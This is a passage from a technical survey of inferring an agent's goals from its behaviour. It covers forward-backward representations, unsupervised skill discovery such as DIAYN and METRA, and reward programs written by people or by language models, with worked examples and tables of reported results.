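A third forward-backward method, which infers the least, scored highest, at 76.6%. At every step it finds the state that the demonstrator reached ten steps later and uses the B of that state as its z. It follows one recorded path and has no policy for what to do after the path ends. Path-following methods like this one lost their small lead when the researchers started the agent from positions unlike those in the demonstration. Shah and colleagues had already found that a method can predict moves well without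 recovering the reward, and a high imitation score doesn't show that a method has recovered it either.

Averaging B discards the order of the states, much as the restaurant rule does. Pirotta and colleagues found that this did no harm in their tests, where each state includes the body's speed. Averaging also assumes that the demonstrator has one goal throughout. When the demonstrator switched between yoga poses every 100 steps, only the methods that change z during the demonstration were applicable.

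### Two goals with one vector

For example, a two-dimensional network might learn B = (1,0) for the sink and B = (0,1) for both the kettle and the toaster. All three states are equally common.

| Reward at sink, kettle, toaster | z |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1/3, 0) |
| 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1/3) |
| 0, 0, 1 | (0, 1/3) |
| 0, 1, −1 | (0, 0) |

An agent that wants the kettle and an agent that wants the toaster have the same vector z and therefore the same policy, so searching over z cannot distinguish them. Longer demonstrations don't help, because an hour at the kettle and an hour at the toaster both average to (0,1). An agent that wants the kettle and dislikes the toaster gets the zero vector, the same as an agent that wants nothing.

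This failure differs from the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described, in which several rewards fit the same behaviour. The two agents here behave differently, and an observer with a list of the two goals could tell them apart, but the network no longer distinguishes them. A third dimension, with B = (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), would restore the distinction.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that, in general, the space needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs to represent the successor measures exactly. Exact representation guarantees that the space covers every reward. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. A robot's joints move continuously, so the space would need infinitely many dimensions, which no real network can have.

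Some goals lie outside the space for another reason. Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, and wants to take both equally often. Any reward that favours one action leads to a policy that always takes it, and a reward that favours neither gives no reason to mix them evenly. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that the ordinary method may contain no policy for a goal such as pure exploration. The paper's version also rewards randomness during training, and the length of z then sets how random the policy is.

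To find a policy for such a goal, they sample 1,024 vectors, estimate where each vector's policy would take the agent, and keep the best policy. In a simple two-dimensional test, the ordinary method scored 0.37 on pure exploration and theirs scored 0.90, while both scored 0.99 on standard rewards. The guarantee that every such goal has a nearly optimal policy somewhere in the space again assumes that the space has unlimited dimensions.

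### A humanoid robot

Cetin, Touati and Ollivier point out in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) that early forward-backward networks worked only on toy problems and fairly simple locomotion. Their improved version matched agents trained on a single task with full access to its reward. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), Tirinzoni and colleagues explain that undirected exploration with a complicated body rarely produces useful movements, so the network may learn policies that have little to do with the tasks people care about. The researchers therefore used recordings of human motion to steer the training.

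In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to a real humanoid robot with 29 joints. They trained its policy in simulation with 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long. A second network compares the robot's movements with the recordings and rewards resemblance. Poses, movements and written rewards all become vectors in one space. A pose becomes its B vector, and a movement becomes a sequence of vectors. The same policy made the robot dance, crouch, and walk backwards with its arms raised. For the last of these, they added a reward for walking backwards to a reward for raising the arms.

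Searching the space can also correct a poor vector. With a 4 kg weight fixed to its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg within five seconds. The researchers searched in simulation for a better vector, without changing the network, and the robot then balanced for more than 15 seconds. They acknowledge that the range of behaviours depends on the motions used in training.

### How data and dimension select the goals

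With these networks, people still choose the possible goals, but they do it by picking the training recordings and setting d, the dimension of the space, instead of writing a list. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) shows why setting d as high as the hardware allows, as the kettle example might suggest, can backfire.

Most methods train policies on vectors in random directions. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly at right angles to anything the agent can actually do, so every policy earns about the same reward and the program cannot distinguish good ones from bad. The average variance in reward between policies is (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/d, where d is the number of dimensions and the λs measure how much the achievable behaviours vary along independent directions. Multiplying the number of dimensions by ten without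 adding achievable behaviours therefore reduces the variance to a tenth. In tests, conventional training failed almost completely at 750 and 1,000 dimensions in two of three simulated bodies.

Bendib and colleagues drew the training vectors from short pieces of recorded behaviour instead. Performance then held up fairly well as d grew, and the average score across several methods rose by 20%. Mixing random directions back in usually made the results worse. The broad proposals that would protect the filter in Block Words have a drawback here, because no behaviour serves most of the broad goals. But a network trained mainly on recorded behaviour may do badly on goals that are feasible but rare in the recordings.

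The training procedure also introduces errors. F and the policy depend on each other, and in a test with three states and three actions, Zheng and colleagues found that the network had not reached the right answer after 100,000 training steps. Their simpler version learns F only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. It converged in the small test and scored 24% higher on average over ten benchmark domains, though lower in two. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) finds that inferring a z from demonstrations is brittle when the environment's physics differ from those in training, and proposes two variants that guard against the worst case within a range of possible physics.

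### The naming problem

If a search succeeds and returns a z of fifty numbers, an observer can use the vector to predict what the agent will do from any position, but can't tell from it what the agent wants. A reward fitted to a language model's answers has the same problem, because it scores each answer without giving a reason. Subgoals are easier to interpret because each is a place, though an observer may still not know why the agent is going there.

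The coordinates of z have no fixed meaning. Zheng and colleagues note that rotating F and B together leaves their products unchanged, so two networks can contain the same policies but use different numbers for the same goal. Even within one network, vectors and goals do not correspond one to one. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues point out in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the ambiguity between rewards carries over to their vectors. Li and colleagues also got several vectors for a single arm-raising reward by computing z from different samples of the training states, and these vectors made the robot raise its arms in different ways.

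One way to interpret a vector z is to convert it back into a reward for each state, r(s) = z·C⁻¹B(s), where C is the average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ. For the kettle's vector, (0, 1/3), this gives 0 at the sink and 1/2 at both the kettle and the toaster. These rewards describe an agent that likes the kettle and the toaster equally, although the true agent wanted only the kettle.

Li and colleagues call their space interpretable. When they plotted its vectors in two dimensions, similar styles of movement formed clusters, and a vector halfway between two others produced a sensible intermediate movement. This is good evidence that nearby vectors produce similar behaviour. But people recognised the clusters because they already knew which movements had been encoded, and the same style of movement can serve many purposes.

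A person could instead compute vectors for rewards with known meanings, such as crouching or raising an arm, and name an unknown z after the closest one. But this again requires a list of candidate goals, and if the right goal is not on it, z gets the wrong name, just as the agent that wanted water seemed to want tea.

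## Skills that an agent discovers without a reward

A program can also collect goals through unsupervised skill discovery, in which an agent moves around an environment with no task and learns a limited set of behaviours, called skills, that an observer can tell apart. Each skill comes with the reward function it was trained to maximise, so the skills provide a list of goals that nobody wrote. Forward-backward networks, by contrast, are meant to prepare an agent for every reward at once. The main purpose of skill discovery was to help robots learn later tasks faster, and inferring goals was a side use.

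### A reward for being recognisable

At the start of each episode, the program draws a random label z, say a number from 1 to 50, and the policy receives it as an extra input until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, sees the states the agent visits and estimates q(z|s), the probability that the label is z given the state s. In each state the agent's reward is

log q(z|s) − log p(z)

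where p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. At first the labels make no difference to what the agent does. But the discriminator learns to use any accidental difference between them, and the reward then makes the difference larger.

The formula comes from mutual information, which measures how much the state reveals about the skill:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = E[log p(z|s) − log p(z)]

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees a state, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Computing the true p(z|s) would mean adding up how often every skill visits every state, so the method uses the discriminator's q(z|s) instead. This can only lower the average, because

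E[log p(z|s)] − E[log q(z|s)] = E[KL(p‖q)] ≥ 0

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is never negative. The average reward is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and equals it when the discriminator's probabilities are correct.

With two equally likely skills and natural logarithms, the rewards are as follows.

| Probability the discriminator gives the true skill | Reward |
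|---|---|
| 10% | −1.61 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.59 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

When the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 90%, the reward is log 0.9 − log 0.5, or 0.59. If it always gives its guess 90% and is right nine times in ten, the reward is 0.59 nine times and −1.61 once. The average is 0.37, which equals the mutual information. If it gave the same guesses only 70%, the average would fall to 0.25.

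### What emerged in 2018

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, applied this reward to simulated robots. Their method, DIAYN, adds a bonus for acting randomly. To remain recognisable while acting randomly, a skill has to stay well away from the states that other skills visit. DIAYN also draws all labels with equal probability. When the researchers let the program learn these probabilities, as an earlier method did, it drew the labels of the most distinctive skills more and more often. The other skills stopped improving, and the effective number of skills fell by a factor of ten.

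A simulated two-legged cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk in curves, though never in a straight line. In several standard tests, one of the skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward.

### From distinguishable to distant

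With two skills, the reward can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. A robot that lifts its left foot for one label and its right foot for the other already gets the maximum, so walking somewhere wouldn't increase its reward.

In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot on 100 skills. When the discriminator's input included the robot's full motion, down to every joint, the reward rose faster than in any other version, but most skills were motionless poses. The skills covered 22.2% of the range of speeds, rotations and tilts that the researchers measured. Removing the joints from the discriminator's input raised coverage to 49.6%.

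Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, changed the objective so that skills have to end up far apart. They replaced mutual information with a related quantity based on the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart two distributions lie as well as whether they overlap. A network φ maps each state to a point, and the reward for a step from s to s′ is

(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

In METRA, z is a direction, and φ can change by at most 1 in a single step. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the net distance φ moves in direction z. If lifting a foot takes three steps, it can earn at most 3, while walking to a place 50 steps away can earn 50. Because METRA measures distance in steps, it also works when the agent sees only camera images, where the difference between two pictures is a poor measure of how far apart the places are. METRA was the first such method to discover varied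 ways of moving from images alone for a simulated quadruped and a humanoid.

Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, later scored DIAYN and METRA by counting the squares of floor that a simulated ant visited, subtracting one for each square in a hazardous area. On a floor with hazardous holes, DIAYN scored about 4 and METRA 1,179.

Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, point out a weakness in rewarding distance. A walking cycle ends in almost the same pose as it began, so if the program records the pose relative to the body, the METRA reward for the whole cycle is zero. They therefore built their method on DIAYN. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, also stay close to mutual information. They estimate how often each skill visits each state, reward it for going where the others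 don't, and add a separate reward for states that are new to the skill. A parameter λ controls how strongly the method separates the skills, and at λ = 1 the part of the objective that separates them is exactly the mutual information.

### Looking up a goal in the catalogue

To use the catalogue for goal inference, an observer records the states an unknown agent visits and chooses the skill that the discriminator finds most probable over the whole record:

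ẑ = argmax over z of q(z|s₁) × q(z|s₂) × … × q(z|s_T)

Because all labels start out equally likely, this amounts to Bayes' rule with each state treated as a separate piece of evidence. The inferred goal is the reward function of the chosen skill. Like averaging B over a demonstration, this method ignores the order of the states.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested this matching step as a way to imitate an expert. On the cheetah, the chosen skill reproduced an expert standing upright, flipping or falling on its face, but not one doing a handstand. They also ran 600 matching tasks on simpler control problems. The closest of 50 skills matched the expert better than the closest of 5, and higher discriminator scores were associated with closer matches. But the "experts" in these 600 tasks were skills from other runs of DIAYN, so they behaved in ways DIAYN tends to produce, and imitating a person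 or an agent trained on a real task would be a harder test.

When the right skill is missing from the list, as with the handstand, the discriminator can still assign a high probability to a skill that fits badly, just as the observer in the kitchen became sure that the goal was tea.

Skill discovery finds goals that an agent could pursue in an environment. This is weaker than finding a particular agent's goal, since an agent can behave like one of the skills for other reasons. For example, the cheetah's forward-running skill was trained to be recognisable, and speed was only a way to achieve this.

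The entries in a catalogue of skills are also partly arbitrary. Eysenbach and colleagues worked out which pairs of skills are best for a square grid, leaving out the bonus for randomness. One skill can roam the top half and the other the bottom half, but a split into left and right is just as good. An agent heading for the top right corner would match "be in the top half" in the first catalogue and "be on the right" in the second.

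### How many goals the method can find

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, used geometry to ask whether a catalogue of skills built from mutual information could ever be complete. In an environment with three states (sink, fridge and door), each policy spends some share of its time in each state, such as 50%, 30% and 20%, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. A policy that was always at the sink would sit at one corner, but an agent that has to start at the door can't reach that corner. The points it can reach form a smaller shape with straight sides, called a polytope. It has no dents, because any mixture of two achievable points is also achievable.

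A policy's expected reward is the average of the states' rewards, weighted by how much time the policy spends in each state. This average rises steadily in one direction across the shape, so some corner always has the highest value. Every corner is also the best point for some reward, so a complete set of skills would need one at every corner.

Mutual information equals the average KL divergence between each skill's point and the average of all the skills' points. It is largest when the skills are only the policies farthest from that average. These policies are always at corners, so every skill is optimal for some reward. The skills are also all equally far from the average.

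This limits how many skills there can be. With three states, the average point has two unknown coordinates, since the three shares must add up to 100%. The radius of the circle is a third unknown. Each skill adds one equation, because its distance from the average must equal the radius. Three skills are enough to determine all three unknowns, so a fourth corner would lie on the same circle only by coincidence.

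Barring such coincidences, the method finds at most as many distinct skills as there are states, |S|. In one of the paper's three-state examples, it finds just two. The shape can have up to |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, the method finds at most 10 skills, while the shape can have up to 1,048,576 corners. Adding more labels only produces duplicate skills. The researchers also tried including actions in the mutual information, and rewarding the agent for reaching each state in turn. Neither change made the method find every corner.

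The theorem assumes a finite number of states and exact optimisation, and it leaves out DIAYN's bonus for randomness. A robot with continuously moving joints has infinitely many states, so the theorem gives no useful limit on its skills. The theorem also doesn't cover METRA, which maximises a different quantity. But it does show that a set of labels, however large, will not include every goal.

But Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that the average of the skills' points is the best place to start learning when the unknown reward may be the worst possible one. The proof assumes that the agent can adapt in an idealised way that no practical algorithm matches. For goal inference, the result suggests using the catalogue as a starting point for a wider search.

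### Steering the search

In a complicated body, most distinguishable behaviours are useless. When Rho and colleagues used DIAYN and METRA to train a simulated humanoid with 69 controllable joint movements, both methods produced meaningless motion, with METRA moving the arms, legs and head at random. Researchers have therefore begun to specify which behaviours matter.

Rho and colleagues started from 20 recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. A network first gives each recording its own direction in a space of skills. Training then alternates between imitating the recordings and exploring the directions between them, using the DIAYN reward for both. A single recording of sidestepping to the right was enough for the humanoid to learn to sidestep while turning by various amounts. It also learned to punch at many targets from a recording of a punch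 at one fixed target. These goals are new, but closely related to the 20 recordings that people supplied.

COLLIE uses labels instead of recordings. A teacher marks short stretches of behaviour as good, bad or neutral, and the program multiplies the METRA reward by a weight that depends on how close a state is to the labelled ones. In the main tests with the ant, the teacher labelled 40 stretches of 20 steps each. Luan and colleagues compared the result with plain METRA, a version of DoDont (a method originally guided by videos), and a weight they wrote by hand. The score is again the number of safe squares minus the number of hazardous ones.

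| Method | Go north | Stay within a range | Avoid holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METRA, no guidance | −1,426 | −1,247 | 1,179 |
| DoDont, adapted to use labels | 1,307 | −428 | 1,132 |
| COLLIE | 1,333 | 362 | 1,149 |
| Weight written by hand | 1,381 | 621 | 1,296 |

The labels made a large difference in the first two tasks and none in the third. With only ten labels, the score for going north fell to 801 and varied widely between runs. The figure of forty labels understates how much the researchers specified, because the teacher was a program that applied rules they had written for each task, and those rules already defined the wanted behaviour.

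A language model can also guide skill discovery, as in a method called LGSD. Rho and colleagues argue that such guidance is too general to control a body as complicated as their humanoid's.

*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) describes a method in which people sort the agent's behaviour into named categories, such as running or kicking a ball, and the program reserves an equal share of the skills for each category. The main experiments used 1,400 simulated labels. With 40, the method still did better than one that received no human feedback. In a small test on a two-dimensional navigation task, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes. This produced similar skills, although their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time.

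This comes close to solving the naming problem, because a person sees a behaviour the agent has found and names it. The labelling program lets people add categories as they go, up to a preset maximum. But it marks all other behaviour as irrelevant and steers the agent away from it, so a goal that nobody expected may never enter the catalogue. In the robot experiments, the relevant categories were also the tasks on which the researchers later tested the skills. The categories therefore served as a list of candidate goals, and the agent only learned how to achieve them.

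Even the less guided methods depend on choices of this kind, because someone must decide which differences between behaviours count, even if nobody lists any goals. In 2018, Eysenbach and colleagues improved the ant's performance on a navigation task by giving the discriminator only the position of the ant's centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where the ant went. Cui and colleagues used three discriminators, one for speed and rotation, one for tilt and one for the joints, which raised coverage from 49.6% to 58.7%.

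### Strategies in a language model

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models. The label is a strategy number from 1 to 5 at the start of the prompt, and the behaviour is the model's written answer. The method needs no discriminator, because a language model can compute how probable an answer is under each label. For each word piece in the answer, the reward compares its probability under the chosen label with its average probability under all five. The model also receives a reward for correct answers.

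An added reward was meant to make a model's repeated attempts at a problem less alike. In a small arithmetic task, a model trained only for correctness solved 79.3% of problems whether it had one attempt or five, because its attempts were nearly identical. With the added reward, it solved 89.7% in five attempts but only 39.0% in one. The model favoured different arithmetic operations under different labels.

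The researchers then trained three open models on 2,000 school mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others. The table shows how the share of test problems solved within several attempts changed from each original model to its trained version.

| Model | Trained for correctness | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | +3.8% | +7.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +2.8% | +3.6% |
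| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | +5.2% | −9.8% |

The gain for Llama is small, and Shah and colleagues left out runs in which training failed. They suggest that the smallest model did worse because it has less capacity and had already been trained more heavily. The method generally did not improve the trained models' results on programming problems.

The five labels are closer to methods than to goals, because the model earns the same reward for a correct answer under every label. An observer could work out which label makes a given answer most probable, much as DIAYN matches a trajectory to a skill. That would identify how the model approached the problem, but the researchers set the goal of answering correctly.

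## Goals written as reward programs

A reward program is a goal written as computer code. It takes a record of what an agent did and returns a score. A person can read it, unlike a vector of fifty numbers, and a computer can run it on new behaviour to check how far the agent got. Code can also express goals that depend on what the agent has already done. For example, one man set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. Expressing that goal requires keeping track of the spaces he has used, which a short program can do and a reward for being in a particular place can't.

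### Games that people made up

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to invent goals. Participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, and each made up a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers kept 98 games and translated them by hand into a small programming language.

Each program has a section of preferences, which describe what the player should do, and a scoring section, which turns them into points. It may also have rules for setting up the room and for ending the game. The smallest building blocks are predicates, which are true or false at a given moment, such as "the agent holds the ball". Temporal operators place them in time:

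- `once` requires a predicate to be true at a single moment.
- `hold` requires it to stay true for a stretch of time.
- `hold-while` requires something else to happen during that stretch.
- `at-end` checks the end of the game.
- `then` puts the other conditions in order.

One participant's game was to throw a ball against a wall and then catch or touch it, for one point each time. In simplified form, the program is:

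```
preference wall_bounce
  there is a ball b and a wall w
  then
    once        agent holds b
    hold-while  b is moving and agent does not hold b
                b touches w
    once        agent holds b or touches b

scoring
  count(wall_bounce)
```

An interpreter steps through a recording of play and adds a point whenever it finds these stages in order, so a ball that misses the wall scores no points.

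To check their translations, the researchers ran the programs on recordings of the participants. Of the 98 people, 86 satisfied at least one part of their own program and 56 satisfied every part. The translations therefore capture much of what people meant. The unsatisfied parts are harder to interpret, because the researchers offered no reward for playing the games and some people may have failed at their own games.

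The games also shared many parts. The researchers counted 126 structures, such as "a ball is moving and nobody holds it", and the five most common made up 47.5% of all uses. Half the structures appeared only once. A generator that recombines common parts can therefore produce many plausible goals, but it will often miss the unusual ones.

### Generating new games

Davidson and colleagues built a generator that searches for programs with a high score f(g) = θ·φ(g), where φ(g) is a list of 89 features of the program g, such as its length, whether it uses every object it mentions, and whether anyone in the recordings ever satisfied its conditions. To set the weights θ, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by replacing a random part with random code, then trained the weights to score the original above the copies.

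The search uses MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best program of each kind instead of the best overall. It sorts programs into 2,000 cells according to the activities they contain, such as throwing or stacking. At each step it picks a stored program at random and changes part of it or swaps parts with another program. It keeps the new program if the matching cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring program. The search began with random programs, none of them human games, and made about six million attempts.

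Half of the 2,000 resulting programs scored higher than the median human game, but this shows only that the search was good at raising the score. The researchers therefore asked another 100 people to rate games from 1 to 5 without knowing each game's source. Generated games were "matched" if they shared a cell with a human game and "unmatched" if they didn't.

| Average rating | Human games | Matched | Unmatched |
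|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

Human and matched games showed no statistically significant difference on any question. Unmatched games did significantly worse on understandability, fun and human-likeness. The full gap is probably larger, because the researchers left out the ten unmatched games with the lowest program scores. The raters agreed only weakly with one another.

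Human games occupy only 47 of the 2,000 cells, so the good result covers about 2% of what the generator produced. In one unmatched game, each dodgeball in a bin earns 40 points multiplied by the number of credit cards or CDs in the same bin. Both activities make sense separately, but few people would combine them. Simple throwing games scored highest, and games with higher scores tended to be rated less creative. In the journal version of the paper, *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) also report signs that the score overfits the human games, and note that a single score doesn't account for differences between people.

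### Inferring a game from play

The researchers suggested using such programs as a prior for inferring goals. *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes their first step toward this. Participants launched a ball across a two-dimensional scene with bins, conveyor belts and portals. They invented 394 goals, such as landing the ball in a bin without hitting a portal, and then demonstrated each goal with at least six shots.

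A shot has one of 100 strengths and one of 360 angles, so a program can simulate all 36,000 possible shots and score each one under every goal. This simulation replaces the planner used in Block Words. The method then blurs the scores slightly to give near misses some credit and computes the likelihood of each goal with the usual Boltzmann rule.

The method picked the right goal more often than chance in every level and for every list length from two to eight goals, but the fit was loose. The average log-probability of a shot was about −9.7 under its own goal and −10.5 under random shooting, so the goal made the shot only about twice as probable. Over six shots, this ratio grows to about ninety, but another goal for the same level may explain the shots nearly as well. The data include people's misses, which were common.

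This experiment still used a list of candidates, though people had invented every goal on it. In the open-ended version, which the researchers left for later work, a program would propose the goals from the shots alone.

### Rewards that a language model writes

GRACE, a method developed at Apple, does generate reward programs from behaviour. Earlier systems had language models write rewards from a description of the task, or improved the programs by checking them against the true reward. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, start instead from recordings of an expert and of an agent that moves at random. The method has five steps:

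1. A language model reads some of the recordings and writes a first set of reward functions in Python.
2. A program measures each function's fitness, meaning how well it separates expert states from the rest.
3. It picks functions to improve, favouring those with high fitness. For each one, the language model sees the code, examples of states that the function scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and writes a corrected version.
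4. The fittest functions, old and new, survive to the next round.
5. After many rounds, a new agent trains on the best function for a limited time. Its trajectories join the random ones as negative examples, and the search starts again.

Steps 3 and 4 are an evolutionary search in which the language model generates the mutations. Unlike a space of vectors, code has no gradient for the search to follow.

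The fitness of a reward function r is

f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_negative[log(1 − D(s))]

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes the recorded action. D(s) estimates the probability that a state came from the expert. Fitness approaches its maximum of 0 when every expert state has a high reward and every negative state has a low one.

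BabyAI is a grid world in which agents follow instructions such as "go to the red ball". An early reward function for it gave full reward when the agent stood next to the target, or when the target had vanished from the grid, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. Mutations later changed this so that the agent got full reward only when the target was in the cell directly in front of it. In another function, the language model corrected a wrong number for the colour yellow and added boxes to the objects the function recognised.

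### How well agents learn from the written rewards

Sapora and colleagues first tested GRACE on four simulated bodies from MuJoCo, a standard set of movement tasks. They compared it with training on the true reward and with two older methods, GAIL and AIRL, which train a neural network to distinguish the expert from the learner and use its output as the reward. The numbers are the average true rewards the trained agents collected.

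| Body | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 2106 | 1902 | 2056 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 2229 | 790 | 1982 | 2108 |
| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 6085 | 3871 | 5521 | 4308 |
| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 5921 | 4772 | 6521 | 6512 |

GRACE came close to the true reward on the hopper and the ant. The walker results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 600. On the humanoid, both older methods did better than GRACE when they had 200 demonstrations. The researchers suspect that language models struggle to reason about long lists of numbers, and the humanoid's state is the longest. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

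In BabyAI, GRACE had 8 expert trajectories per task and GAIL had 2,000. The table shows a selection of the success rates.

| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open a door in a given place | 39% | 40% | 100% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Sort objects by colour (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
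| Many tasks with one reward function | 95% | 31% | 92% |

Agents can do better with a written reward than with the true one because the true reward comes only on success, while the written one gives partial credit for getting closer. Sapora and colleagues designed the three new tasks themselves, in case the language model had already seen code for the public ones. GRACE did poorly on all three, but agents trained on the true reward also failed at two of them. Only the third, the matching door, therefore tests the quality of the written reward, and there GRACE did less than half as well as agents trained on the true reward.

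In the last test, the expert data were recordings of people using a phone's Clock app, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and 8 of each of two stopwatch tasks. The reward functions perfectly separated expert states from negative ones, including in recordings held back for testing. Agents then trained on these functions in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone. Sapora and colleagues report strong policies, but they show only a learning curve averaged over the three tasks.

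In the phone tasks and the multi-task version of BabyAI, the reward function also receives the instruction, such as "set a timer 6 hours from now". Much of the goal is therefore known from the start, but a way to check whether the agent has carried out the instruction must still be inferred.

### Two programs with the same fitness

GRACE's fitness depends only on how well a function separates two sets of states, so any feature that differs between them will do. Suppose an agent in a kitchen takes a glass from the cupboard, fills it at the tap and puts it on the table. In the random recordings, the glass never leaves the cupboard. Two candidate programs are:

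```
A: return 5 if glass is on table and glass is full, else -5
B: return 5 if glass is on table, else -5
```

As in the BabyAI tests, only the last state of each expert trajectory counts as an expert state.

| State | Where it occurs | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full glass on the table | Expert recordings | 5 | 5 |
| Empty glass in the cupboard | Random recordings | −5 | −5 |
| Empty glass on the table | Nowhere | −5 | 5 |

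If π(a|s) is 0.25 throughout, both programs have a fitness of −0.03, almost the maximum. Program B is also shorter, so a preference for simple code would favour the wrong one.

Step 5 of GRACE can expose this error. An agent trained on program B has no reason to visit the tap and will probably put an empty glass on the table. GRACE then uses that state as a negative example. If such states make up half of the negatives, B's fitness falls to −3.21, while A's stays at −0.03. But Sapora and colleagues used step 5 only in the MuJoCo tests, because they got good results on BabyAI and the phone tasks without it.

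The same step can also damage a correct program. An agent that trains on program A learns to put a full glass on the table, as the expert does, and its successes also become negative examples. If they make up half of the negatives, the fitness of A falls to −3.21 too. No rule about full glasses can fully restore it, because the same state now appears in both the expert's examples and the negative ones. A rule about an irrelevant difference could restore it, for example if the expert happened to put the glass nearer the wall. In MuJoCo, the researchers changed the reward only when its fitness on the new trajectories was low, but A's fitness is low here, so that condition would not protect it.

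Some differences between reward programs never show up in training. A third program might reward a glass full of any liquid. If the kitchen has only water, an agent trained on that program behaves exactly like one trained on A, so no amount of training there can distinguish the two programs. Ng and Russell described this non-identifiability, and writing the reward as code doesn't remove it.

GRACE made errors of this kind in practice. In a task with two doors, it often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the agent had to open them. Only the end of the demonstration counted as positive, and by then both doors are open whichever came first. In the colour-sorting task, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both objects, wherever they landed. Sapora and colleagues say that a suitable negative example easily fixes such errors, but choosing one requires someone who already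 knows the goal.

The negative examples in the phone tasks came from other apps, such as the calculator and the calendar. A function that only checked whether the Timer tab was open might have separated them from the timer demonstrations. The language model's function goes much further and compares the digits on the screen with the time in the instruction. This comparison was hardly necessary for a good fitness score and came mostly from the model's prior knowledge of timers. The same knowledge would lead the model to infer the wrong goal for a user with an unusual purpose.

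### What a reader can learn from the code

The timer function gives a reward of 0.2 for having the Timer tab open, up to 0.7 for typing the first digits correctly and 100 for the exact time. The 0.2 is there to help an agent learn, and doesn't mean that the user enjoys looking at the Timer tab. The code mixes what the user wants with hints about how to get it, so a reader has to separate the two.

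The function also gives full reward whether or not the timer is running, even though the user may need it to be running. If the instruction contains no number, the function defaults to one minute. Programmers often include defaults to prevent crashes, but this one is a guess about what the user wants.

The hopper's reward function is harder to read because its inputs are numbered features with no names. Its comments describe a strong bonus for negative values of feature 0, but the code penalizes them. One line adds twice the smaller of 0 and the feature to the reward, which lowers the reward by 2 when the feature is −1. Another line subtracts a further 0.5, for a total penalty of 2.5, compared with 2 for a value of +1.

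The largest bonus in that function is three times feature 5, added whenever feature 5 is positive. In the standard version of the task, this feature is the hopper's forward speed, and the true reward is mainly for moving forward. So the search found something close to the goal, but a reader needs the list of features to recognize it.

### Goals that are hard to write as code

The predicates limit what the language for bedroom games can express. Davidson and colleagues added predicates as they worked through the 98 descriptions, so the language fits the games that people happened to invent. They left out two games as too complex, including one that referred directly to the controls of the experiment, and the program could never have proposed a similar game. They also had no clear way to write a goal such as "I want to do well in school", because people differ over what counts as doing well.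 They suggest, as one option, representing such a goal as a probability distribution over several programs.

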